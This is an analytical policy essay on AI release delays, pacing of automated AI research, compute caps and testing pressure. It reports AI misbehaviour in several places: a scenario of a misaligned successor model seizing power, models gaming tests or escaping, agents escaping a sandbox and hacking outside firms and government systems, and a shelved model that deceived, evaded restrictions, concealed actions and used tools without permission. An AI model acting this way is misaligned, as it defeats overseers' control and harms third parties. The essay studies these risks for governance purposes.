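The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that a large state can draw smaller ones into trade and then exploit their dependence. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply chains, applies this idea to AI. The conditions for it seem to exist. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power for frontier AI, and that all fifty of the top-ranked models come from these two countries. To keep their access, other governments may have to accept terms such as limits on working with China.

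In June Washington showed that it can cut customers off when it told Anthropic to stop giving foreign governments, companies and individuals access to Fable and Mythos, as the law firm Cravath (2026) noted. But using this power gives customers a reason to find suppliers that Washington does not control. Chen points out that Chinese suppliers' share of China's AI chip market rose from less than 10 per cent before the United States restricted exports in 2022 to nearly 50 per cent three years later.

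How quickly customers can switch suppliers depends on what they are buying. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) argues that control over a supply chain depends on market share but also on factors such as the cost of switching and the time it takes to build new capacity. A new chip industry takes years to build, while replacing a model can be much easier. The startup Lindy, for example, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek. A country that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it even if the developer's government objects. Most of America's leverage therefore comes from chips and cloud services, which companies could still sell under a rule on model releases. Sacks's 80 per cent target, when it means computing power, also depends on products that such a rule would not restrict.

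The second camp can answer that models help to sell the rest of the technology. *Tokenpolitik*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Huawei offers governments data centres, chips, software and maintenance together, so even a weaker chip can be attractive as part of a cheap package. DeepSeek has tuned its V4 model to run on Huawei's chips. If a country picks a Chinese model and buys Chinese hardware to run it, that choice could last for years.

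This is the best argument that delay causes a lasting loss, but eight weeks seems unlikely to decide many such deals. The US export programme called for proposals in March 2026 and was still reviewing them in July. An American bidder could also offer the models it already sells. The link between model and hardware is loose, since many American companies that try Chinese models run them on US-based platforms.

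### When a short delay would cost a state power

A short delay could do serious harm through lost domestic productivity in only two cases. In the first, the new model makes possible valuable work that no model on sale can do, and firms are ready to use it almost at once. In the second, the delay slows research, so the loss grows from year to year.

A required wait before release would do harm through lost market share only if several things were true together. A developer outside the rule would need to have a comparable model on sale during the wait. Important customers would have to be choosing a supplier in those weeks and be unwilling to switch back later. Their choice of model would also have to determine their choice of chips, cloud services or something else that a government could credibly threaten to withhold.

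Kimi K3 already seems to be the rival model, at least for some kinds of work. The other conditions are more likely to hold when a delay has no fixed end. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target", and a foreign government planning a data centre would have the same difficulty. It could plan around an eight-week wait, but if it didn't know when it would get the next American model, it would have good reason to look for another supplier.

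## The case for acting before release instead

The first two camps argue about the effects of making customers wait. The third camp thinks the important date is earlier, when a company's own staff and AI agents start using a new model to build the next one. A rule that delays only sales does not restrict this internal work, and may make it more dangerous by keeping everyone else further behind.

*Beware delaying public deployment* makes this argument step by step. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI company loses control of its systems. The essay is mainly about disasters in which an AI system seizes power, either in pursuit of goals that no human has or on behalf of one person or a small group.

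### How a model shapes its successors

The argument starts with a loop. A company finishes a model that can do AI research by itself and uses it internally to build a stronger model, which it releases to the public. If the stronger model is both inclined and able to take over, it does. Otherwise, the company puts it to work on research too, and the loop repeats.

The essay argues that testing each model before release and holding back the dangerous ones would come too late, because by then the internal model has already determined its successor's goals. Such testing seems sensible because the takeover in *AI 2027* happens after a release. But earlier in that story, in late 2027, a model called Agent-4 fully automates AI research and builds Agent-5, whose goals are not the ones people intended. By December, company and government leaders defer to Agent-5. A descendant of Agent-5 kills off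 humanity in 2030, but a regulator would have to act years before then.

According to the essay, a government probably couldn't rely on refusing to release such a model. The model might behave well in tests to pass them, or outmanoeuvre the people deciding on its release. Competition would also push those people to approve something so useful. If they still refused, the model might escape, or somebody might steal its weights and release it.

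A long wait also causes problems. AI research gets further ahead of what outsiders can see, and the few people with access gain power over everyone else. Safety researchers outside the company have to work with weaker tools. The first camp hopes that limited access will solve some of these problems, but the essay's guess is that a programme like Project Glasswing misses most of the benefits, because society learns what a model can do through wide use.

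For models that can nearly or fully automate AI research, the essay proposes that companies release them to the public before using them for research, which reverses the usual order. One objection is that a company learns how a model behaves by using it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. The essay grants this some force but says it would be better for companies to learn this somewhere less risky than AI research.

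The importance of waiting a few extra weeks depends on how much AI speeds up research. IFP, a Washington think tank, notes that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028. In a simple forecast by the research organisation METR, AI does over 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. Anthropic's tests suggest that progress sped up with the Mythos models, while Epoch AI had found no speed-up as of August 2026. If Epoch AI is right, the gap between internal and released models grows slowly during a wait. But a model could pass a flaw in its goals to its successor however fast research moves.

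### Misuse and rivals' research

The essay also gives the case against its own position, which is that anyone who can buy a model can try to use it for a cyberattack or a biological weapon. It describes the risk of a catastrophe from Mythos-level models as quite low, but accepts that delaying more dangerous models would probably help in the short term. It leaves open whether delay would help over one to five years, because gradual release teaches people about the risks and gives defenders better tools. It concludes that delay is probably harmful in the longer run.

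It even concedes that the best policy against misuse might be to keep public models well behind internal ones, so that defenders always have the advantage. This would be expensive and take a lot of discipline. If a much stronger model then reached the public all at once, society would be less prepared than if public models had improved steadily.

The objection about rivals may be more serious, and the essay calls it "plausibly the biggest downside" of public release. Once a model is on sale, other companies can distil it or use it for their own research, which speeds up the whole field and shrinks the leader's advantage. The essay's guess, made without estimating either side, is that the benefits of release still outweigh this, partly because developers can block such uses, as Anthropic has tried to do with Fable 5.

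A release rule might also be a useful first step towards controls on development. According to the essay, this is very possible, but people who support a rule for that reason should say so. The essay recommends against delaying public release without also slowing development and internal use.

### From an open letter to a legal waiting period

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July 2026 open letter from employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development. More than 1,300 people eventually signed, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. As Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, they were asking for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for an immediate slowdown. They blamed the same pressure as in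 the two-firm example.

The letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into outside companies, including Hugging Face. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He added that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to prepare.

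In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further, saying that companies must improve their models more slowly. It gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helped to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is the Hugging Face breach. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

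He said he hadn't wanted a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He believed they would learn a great deal from today's models, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

The essay's proposal has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, which Anthropic committed to doing immediately. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Altman and Elon Musk backed the call for a slowdown, and Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a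 rare case of competing labs agreeing on something so critical.

It was less clear what they had agreed on. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complained that no one knew what pacing meant or how to carry it out. In November, Amodei (2026) answered in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* with an outline for a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept embedded evaluators. The law would let the government block a model's training or internal use as well as its release.

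The law would also impose a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which nobody could use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. An agency could make this period much longer. The company could still sell the model during the wait, so this is nearly the opposite of a release delay. If the waiting period for Mythos Preview had started on 24 February, when staff first used it, Anthropic would have had to keep it out of such research until between 25 April and 25 May. Project Glasswing could still have gone ahead on 7 April, as it did.

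But training often continues after internal use begins, so a required testing period needs a clear starting point. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests filing a short digital fingerprint of each saved version with an auditor. The company could then use that version only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. The delay would start at 10 days and might later rise to 90. The proposal lets the company keep training the model in the meantime, because a ban on further training would give developers a reason to save fewer versions for testing.

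### What Anthropic itself delayed

Amodei's November essay also describes four delays that Anthropic chose for itself. They affect different stages of a model's life:

| What Anthropic delayed | For how long | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Other research and sales of existing models |
| Use of each new frontier model in research to improve later models | 14 days after training, as an experiment | Testing, other internal use and sales |
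| General release of some new frontier models | Until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse | Research and internal use |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | While it tested the model and strengthened monitoring | Limited internal use |

Only the pause in general releases resembles what the first camp wants. The six-week delay applies to pretraining, according to the passage of the essay reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Some news coverage conflated the delays. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's public release and to employees' use of it, both of which come long after pretraining. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) keeps the delays separate and adds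 that no security incident prompted the pretraining delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights better and improve alignment, meaning how reliably a model acts as its developers intend.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway.

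### How much time would this buy?

The AI Futures Project used its model of how AI could speed up its own development to estimate what each delay would achieve. The estimates in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, are medians of very wide ranges. Lifland generously assumes that the 60-to-90-day wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. For the 14-day estimate, Lifland assumes that the wait stays in place throughout the period when AI research accelerates.

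In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to study a later milestone, superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |
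| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

These delays are short because researchers don't stop working during the wait. They use the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose, for illustration, that research moves in proportion to the ability of the AI doing it, and that this ability would double every six months if the company always used its newest model. If the company has to use a model that is *d* days old, ability grows at a rate *r* given by

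*r* = *k* × e^(−*rd*)

where *k* is the growth rate without a wait. A 60-day wait then adds about 38 days to each doubling, and a 14-day wait adds nine or ten. The delay builds up over several doublings, which is why later milestones slip further than earlier ones, but each doubling costs less than the full waiting period.

The six-week pretraining delay does even less. Lifland estimates that it sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continues during those weeks, so the training run can presumably start from better methods. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may well be right about the commercial cost, but a delay can be expensive for one company and hardly slow progress.

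The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks all of this is far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that AI gets out of human control after six more generations of Claude. Six waits of 14 days would then delay the loss of control by 84 days, but only if all progress stopped during each wait. If each generation were one doubling in the example above, the delay would be closer to 57 days. Häggström compares the offer to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop the car.

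Häggström also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors have to do the same. In his view, a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its rivals do. Amodei's position follows the logic of the two-firm example, which is a good reason to want a law, but it doesn't make the law's 60 to 90 days long enough. By Gould and Bostock's estimate, a 60-day wait falls well short of the extra year or two Amodei hoped for.

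Lifland is more positive than Häggström and welcomes even the 14 days as practice. But he recommends a longer legal wait and thinks many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small.

### Limiting the computing power for research

A limit on computing power could slow research more than a waiting period, because it affects how much research a company can do each day as well as which model helps with it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of its computing power that a company may spend on making models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They say that even this delay would probably not prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should therefore use the year to agree on something more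 lasting.

In their example, a company first uses 64 per cent of its computing power for capabilities research and 19 per cent for serving customers. After the change, capabilities research falls to 19 per cent, serving customers rises to 51 per cent, and other research, such as safety, rises from 4 to 11 per cent. Slowing AI this way could therefore give the public more use of existing models, which is what the second camp wants. IFP suggests something similar, but only once automated research passes a danger threshold. Companies would then have incentives to move people and computing power into wider use or safety work.

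Not everyone agrees that the computing power for safety should come from research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) modeled a regulator who can take computing power from research or from customers, within limits on how much service customers lose and how late new capabilities arrive. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, taking computing power only from customers, mostly early on, lowers it to 51 per cent. If the chance starts at 25 per cent, it falls to 14 per cent. Both results are within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also cuts research. This is encouraging for those who would slow releases but not research, since a company with fewer customers to serve could use the spare machines for safety. But delaying a release doesn't require the company to use them that way, and Gan's model excludes long slowdowns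 because it limits how late new capabilities can arrive.

Amodei is open to a cap but prefers to block the training or use of models that lack adequate safeguards, because this rewards companies for making models safer. Lifland supports giving the government that power, but expects endless disputes over which models are safe enough. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), by two of the group's researchers, rates caps and waiting periods about equal, with caps perhaps slightly better, and would ideally combine them. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect in the long run.

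Either rule is hard to enforce, because a company could do the forbidden research on machines it doesn't report. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even delaying internal use therefore requires audited reports on all of a company's computing. Under Larsen and Dean's scheme, companies would log every job, classify it and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. In the longer version of their proposal, they admit that the basic method could not withstand a company determined to cheat, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means six percentage points of all computing power, a company reporting 15 per cent could really be using 21 per cent.

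### The cost to the national lead

Unlike a release delay, a rule that slows research holds back the newest models for everybody, including the state. If the American lead over China is two to three months, as the Asia Society estimates, a waiting period that delays automated research by two months would use up most or all of it. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. If the lead were that long, the same delay would use up between a sixth and a third of it. A one-year delay would use up the whole lead on either estimate, assuming China kept its current pace.

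Slowing American AI progress might not help Chinese companies catch up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier* that if American models improve more slowly, Chinese companies have less to distil or steal. This argument holds only to the extent that Chinese progress depends on copying, and it weakens as Chinese companies approach the frontier.

Parrack (2026) answers in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the real American advantage is in computing power, where the United States leads China by about nine to one. As AI takes over more of the research, computing power increasingly replaces researchers' labour, so the country with more chips can move faster. Suppose American companies have 9 units of computing power to China's 1, and are allowed to spend 15 per cent of it on capabilities research. They would have 1.35 units for that research,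 while China would have 0.64 if it spent 64 per cent, the same share as the company in Larsen and Dean's example.

Parrack also considers what would happen if China pooled its computing power and the United States could not. If four American companies split 1.35 units evenly, each would have about 0.34, roughly half of what a single Chinese project would have. The argument also depends on export controls continuing to keep advanced chips out of China.

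Amodei wants to keep those controls while seeking agreement with China on safety, but he still rejects a complete halt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, but considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. Lifland believes no American lead is long enough, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing to it.

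## Whether rivalry over launches shortens safety testing

All three camps accept that AI companies are in a hurry. The first camp's proposal depends on a narrower claim, that companies test less because they watch one another's launch dates. If they compete over dates but finish their tests anyway, or cut tests for reasons unrelated to rivals, moving the launch date won't help much.

### How fast new models come out

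Releases are speeding up. In *The Release Clock*, Segreto (2026) counted one frontier release every 38 days across the major AI companies in 2023, every 29 days in 2024, every 14 in 2025 and every 8 in 2026.

Such counts depend heavily on which companies they include. *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news site 新智元, reports one release about every 18 days in 2026 for OpenAI and Anthropic together, compared with 73 days in 2023. Adding ten Chinese developers lowers the average to just over six days. The average can fall just because more companies join the industry, so the interval within a single company is a better indicator of pressure on its staff. Anthropic's average interval fell from 46 days in the first half of 2026 to 26 days between July and late September.

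A company can launch models more often without shortening its tests if it tests one model while it trains the next. But a safety team that stays the same size has 43 per cent less time per model when the interval between launches falls from 46 days to 26.

Rivalry is also not the only possible reason for the faster pace. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* describes how the company's staff used early versions of that coding model to improve its training and help deploy later versions. Sam Altman credited this with getting the model out much faster, in a post quoted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude*. At Anthropic, according to 新智元, the share of AI research and development that Claude could lead by itself rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. A company whose engineers work faster will launch more often even if it has no competitors.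 (It may also be able to test faster, which makes a shorter test period harder to interpret.)

Still, companies have good commercial reasons to care about dates. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models*, reports data from Vercel, a cloud platform for software developers, which put the half-life of an AI model in use at just six weeks. Suppose that use of a model really does halve every six weeks, and that a finished model ages just as fast while it waits. A launch delayed by *d* days then loses this share of the model's lifetime use:

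1 − 0.5^(*d*/42)

| Delay | Share of lifetime use lost |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.6 per cent |
| 2 weeks | 21 per cent |
| 8 weeks | 60 per cent |

These estimated losses are probably too high for the market as a whole, because developers can often switch models by changing a line of code, while a hospital or a bank can't. They also apply only to a company that waits alone. If a rule held back every comparable model, a finished model would become outdated more slowly, because fewer new ones would replace it. Still, judging by these numbers, a single day seems to matter very little for sales, and a company that moves its launch by a day seems to be competing mostly for attention.

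### Launching against a rival

There are plenty of examples of launches close together. The evidence that one company changed its date because of another is much thinner.

| Date | What came out | Evidence that a rival affected the date |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI's GPT-4o, a day before Google's annual developer conference | Inference only. Google had announced its date well in advance |
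| 31 January and 2 February 2025 | OpenAI's o3-mini and its "deep research" tool, soon after DeepSeek's R1 | Altman said OpenAI would bring some releases forward, but didn't say which |
| 11 December 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2, after Google's Gemini 3 | Press reports of an earlier date. OpenAI denied that Google determined the week |
| 5 February 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, minutes apart | A press report that Anthropic moved its launch by 15 minutes |
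| 2–3 September 2026 | Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in the same week | Inference only |
| 22 September 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna, hours apart | Inference only |
| 28–29 September 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, then OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol | Inference only. OpenAI launched at its own conference |

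The clearest admission came on 27 January 2025, when Altman responded to DeepSeek's R1, a strong and cheap model, by writing on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". The December 2025 release of GPT-5.2 is a less clear case. Altman had declared a "code red" to focus the company on its core products. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) describes this as an eight-week push to fend off Google. The Verge reported that OpenAI had moved the release forward from later in the month. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the code red had helped with the model but wasn't the reason it came out that week.

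TechCrunch reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both planned to launch at 10 a.m. Pacific time on 5 February, but Anthropic launched 15 minutes early. OODA Loop noted that the two companies were also about to air competing Super Bowl advertisements.

Could these be coincidences? Anthropic launched eight flagship models and OpenAI six in the 265 days to 22 September, by 新智元's count. If each company had picked its dates at random from the roughly 190 weekdays in that period, the expected number of shared launch days would be

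8 × 6 / 190 ≈ 0.25

The two companies shared at least two launch dates, 5 February and 22 September, assuming that the count includes the models launched on those days. Two or more shared dates would occur by chance about 3 per cent of the time, or about 7 per cent if companies launch only on Tuesdays, Wednesdays and Thursdays. This is some sign of coordination or imitation between the two companies, but the test is rough and was applied to dates that had already attracted attention.

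The crowded week in September is weaker evidence, though it looks more dramatic. 新智元 counted at least 42 flagship launches by twelve companies in about 38 weeks. If 42 launches were spread at random over 38 weeks, about one week would have four or more. The count leaves out Google and Meta, so such weeks should be even more common.

Some of those companies were also keeping to a regular schedule. *模型发布当天就过时*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体, reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash was Google's third Flash model in six weeks and Muse Spark 1.3 was Meta's fourth Spark in five months. A company that launches every three weeks will often launch close to another company's release. Meta's model passed Google's on one widely watched index within five hours, but neither company could have arranged its testing around that.

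Tauschek and Wong (2026) point out in *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* that three of the companies introduced their models that week with tighter controls on advanced hacking abilities. Rivalry may have affected the launch dates, but it didn't stop these companies from adding safeguards.

### Why a day's difference proves so little

A company usually sets a model's launch date last, after it has trained the version it intends to sell, run most or all of its tests, written the announcement and reserved the computing power to serve customers. Launching 15 minutes early changes who gets the first headlines but doesn't remove any tests.

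Counter-programming can even give testers more time. If a company finishes its work on Monday but holds the model until Wednesday, the day before a rival's conference, testers have two extra days. Rivalry could shorten testing if a company sets a launch date to beat a rival while testing is still under way, then makes the testing fit. Moving a launch forward by two weeks is much more likely to have this effect than moving it by a day.

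On 22 September, two companies released cheaper models within hours of each other, but outsiders cannot tell from the timing or the prices how many weeks either had spent testing. Nolan (2026), in *What AI slowdown?*, asked whether the companies were in a race to the bottom. They were certainly competing on price, as Opus 5.5 cost 40 per cent less than Opus 5. *Last Week in AI* (2026) noted that Anthropic was also advertising the model partly on its safeguards, which pass cybersecurity requests to an older model.

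### Accounts of shorter tests

The most detailed account of a company shortening its safety tests to meet a launch date concerns GPT-4o. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressured to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks so that the company could launch the model in May. Employees received invitations to the launch party before the tests had begun. The team finished the tests in a week, and one person told the newspaper that "we basically failed at the process". OpenAI acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners.

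This nearly matches the full sequence of events that the first camp describes. OpenAI's leaders set a launch date one day before Google's conference, and the testing had to fit. But we lack evidence that OpenAI chose the date because of Google. It may have wanted a spring launch for other reasons, and an arbitrary deadline can put as much pressure on a safety team as a rival can.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing its newest models from months to days, based on interviews with eight people familiar with the process. Some testers had less than a week with o3, the company's next reasoning model. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers had six months with it and found some dangerous abilities only after two months. People who spoke to the newspaper blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating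 them.

The drop from six months to a week exaggerates how much testing time has shrunk. GPT-4's six months included further development as well as testing, while GPT-4o's week covered only one set of tests. Later models also tend to resemble their predecessors, so testers don't have to start from scratch. But if some dangers only turned up after two months, automating existing tests won't necessarily reveal them sooner.

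METR, the research organisation, said it had tested o3 in "a relatively short time" and only with simple supporting software. A weak result in such a test may mean that the model lacks an ability, or that the testers did not have time to find it.

Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two models released on 5 February 2026, contains more recent evidence. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, first got access to an early version on 24 January, 12 days before launch. It found no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it was probably in a test, so its good conduct proved little. Apollo thought that designing better experiments would take a lot of time and decided not to give a formal assessment, and Anthropic launched the model without Apollo's assessment. According to the report, staff also used Opus 4.6 "under time pressure" to fix the software used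 to evaluate it. Anthropic acknowledges that a model with bad aims could use such work to influence its own results.

That is better evidence of hurried testing than two launches in the same hour, but it doesn't show why Anthropic hurried. The company could have been responding to OpenAI, preparing for its own advertising campaign, or freeing its staff for Mythos Preview, which they began using less than three weeks later.

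### Reports that arrive late

Companies usually publish a safety report, often called a system card or model card, when they release an important model. In 2025 several of these came late:

| Model or tool | Launch | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February | 25 February |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March, as an experimental version | About three weeks later |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | None. OpenAI said it was not a frontier model |
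| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August |

Deep research is the most suggestive of these, because it came out six days after Altman promised to bring some releases forward. Nobody has shown that it was among the releases he meant, and OpenAI said it had tested the tool before giving it to its first customers.

When a report is late, the company may have finished the tests and put off only the writing, which is less urgent than the launch. But customers and outside researchers can't tell whether the tests were finished until the report comes out, and a company that knows nobody will see its results until later has less reason to finish testing on time.

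The April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy also allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This follows the logic of the two-firm example, but OpenAI promised to announce any such adjustment publicly and to make it only if it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

### Cases in which OpenAI waited

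Competition does not always override safety testing, as OpenAI's delays to several models show. In July 2025, it postponed its first open-weight model in years a week before the planned launch. Altman said the company needed more time to test "high-risk areas", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). OpenAI can't recall weights once people have downloaded them, whereas it can withdraw an ordinary model if something goes wrong. The model came out on 5 August, a little over three weeks after OpenAI announced the delay.

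A year later OpenAI slowed a much more important release, its next flagship model, Astra. On 7 August 2026 it said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical hacking abilities, the highest level in its own classification. It expanded testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later OpenAI paused some model work, even though Anthropic had just insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for Anthropic to continue. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that this difference could put the companies on different release schedules while both were preparing to go public.

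This doesn't fit well with the simple version of the first camp's theory, in which a firm can't delay a launch unless its rivals do too. But the wait was short. *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (International Business Times, 2026) dates the release of GPT-6 Astra to 3 September, 27 days after OpenAI said it would slow down. Without the original launch date, nobody outside the company can tell how much of those 27 days was delay.

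### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

The strongest counter-example came on 28 September, when OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, blamed bad results in alignment tests. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reports that the model was more likely than its predecessors to deceive and to exceed its instructions to complete a task. The Chinese journalist 梁 (2026), in *你放假，AI在进化*, adds that when the model ran into a restriction during the tests, it sometimes tried to get around it, concealed what it had done or attempted to use tools without permission. The model was also much better at complex reasoning, so OpenAI was giving up a better product.

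The decision came one day before DevDay, OpenAI's annual developer conference, when the pressure to announce something was presumably highest. OpenAI still launched Dots, an agent that runs continuously in its own cloud environment and keeps working on users' tasks while they are offline. It also launched GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI said nearly matched GPT-6 Astra, according to a headline collected by Last Week in AI. By 梁's account, Sol cost about a fifth as much as Astra. Anthropic had released its own cheaper model, Sonnet 5.5, the day before.

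So OpenAI held back one model without slowing its launches. Soon after, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads its Codex and ChatGPT products, promised that every day for the next 28 days, the company would either ship a clear improvement for most of its coding and work users or reset their usage limits.

Having other products to sell made it much easier to wait. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than four weeks, and Sol gave customers a reason to stay. In the two-firm example, by contrast, a firm that launches second has nothing else to offer in the meantime. A company without a recent flagship, or one that had just lost the lead, might have found it harder to wait.

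Releasing the model could also have been expensive. Some bank analysts quoted by 梁 thought shelving it made commercial sense, since a model that leaked data or damaged a customer's systems could bring lawsuits and regulatory penalties. Earlier that month, Australia's prime minister had disclosed that an experimental OpenAI agent had broken into government systems in June. A company facing those risks could shelve a model that ignores restrictions without being especially altruistic. Askell and colleagues similarly argued that liability and regulation keep drug companies from selling unsafe products too early.

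The case shows that bad test results can stop a release, even of a strong model just before a big event. It is much weaker evidence on whether OpenAI tests for long enough, because the company could have found these problems in two days or two months. Shorter testing is harmful because it can miss flaws, and a company can't withhold a model over a flaw it hasn't found.

Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the decision but objects that a private company made it alone. OpenAI set the threshold, judged the result and decided what to do, so it could do all three differently under more pressure from rivals. Anthropic's pauses also showed real restraint, exercised at the company's own discretion. A legal testing standard would remove some of that discretion, while a fixed waiting period would leave most of it in place.

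### Measuring the effect

Hill and Stein could show that competition makes structural biologists hurry because the Protein Data Bank records when scientists collected their experimental data and when they deposited the finished structure. The time between those dates measures how long they worked on it. The database also includes quality scores, among them standard measures such as how finely the data resolve the positions of atoms.

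In another paper, *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein found that teams that lost a race to publish a structure still received about 45 per cent of the citations that the two competing papers earned between them. But the structural biologists they surveyed overestimated the harm of losing. If AI executives make the same mistake, they might cut testing to launch first and gain less than they expect. Good data on how much companies lose by launching late could reduce that pressure without any new rule.

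AI companies have the equivalent records, but they don't publish them. To test the first camp's claim, a researcher would need to know when the final version of each model reached the testers, which tests the company planned, which it dropped or shortened, and when each outside evaluator got access. The company would also have to disclose every planned launch date, with the day and reason for each change. A simple analysis could then estimate

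*T* = *a* + *b* × *R* + *c* × *X*

where *T* is the number of days of testing, and *R* is 1 if a rival unexpectedly launched a comparable model during the tests and 0 if not. *X* stands for anything else that affects how long testing takes, such as how much the model differs from its predecessor, and *a* is each company's usual test period. If *b* came out at −10, a surprise launch by a rival would cost about ten days of testing. If it came out near zero, the pressure would have to come from somewhere else.

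The rival's launch has to be a surprise because companies plan around launches they expect. If a company knows that a rival's conference is in May, it may start testing earlier, and including such cases in the comparison would make rivalry look harmless.

Even with full disclosure, an answer would take years. Suppose test periods typically vary by ten days either way and a rival's surprise launch shortens them by five days. A study would need about 63 launches with such a surprise and 63 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. OpenAI and Anthropic, together releasing one flagship every 19 days, would take more than six years to produce that many. Including all the major companies, at Segreto's rate of one release every eight days, would shorten this to less than three years.

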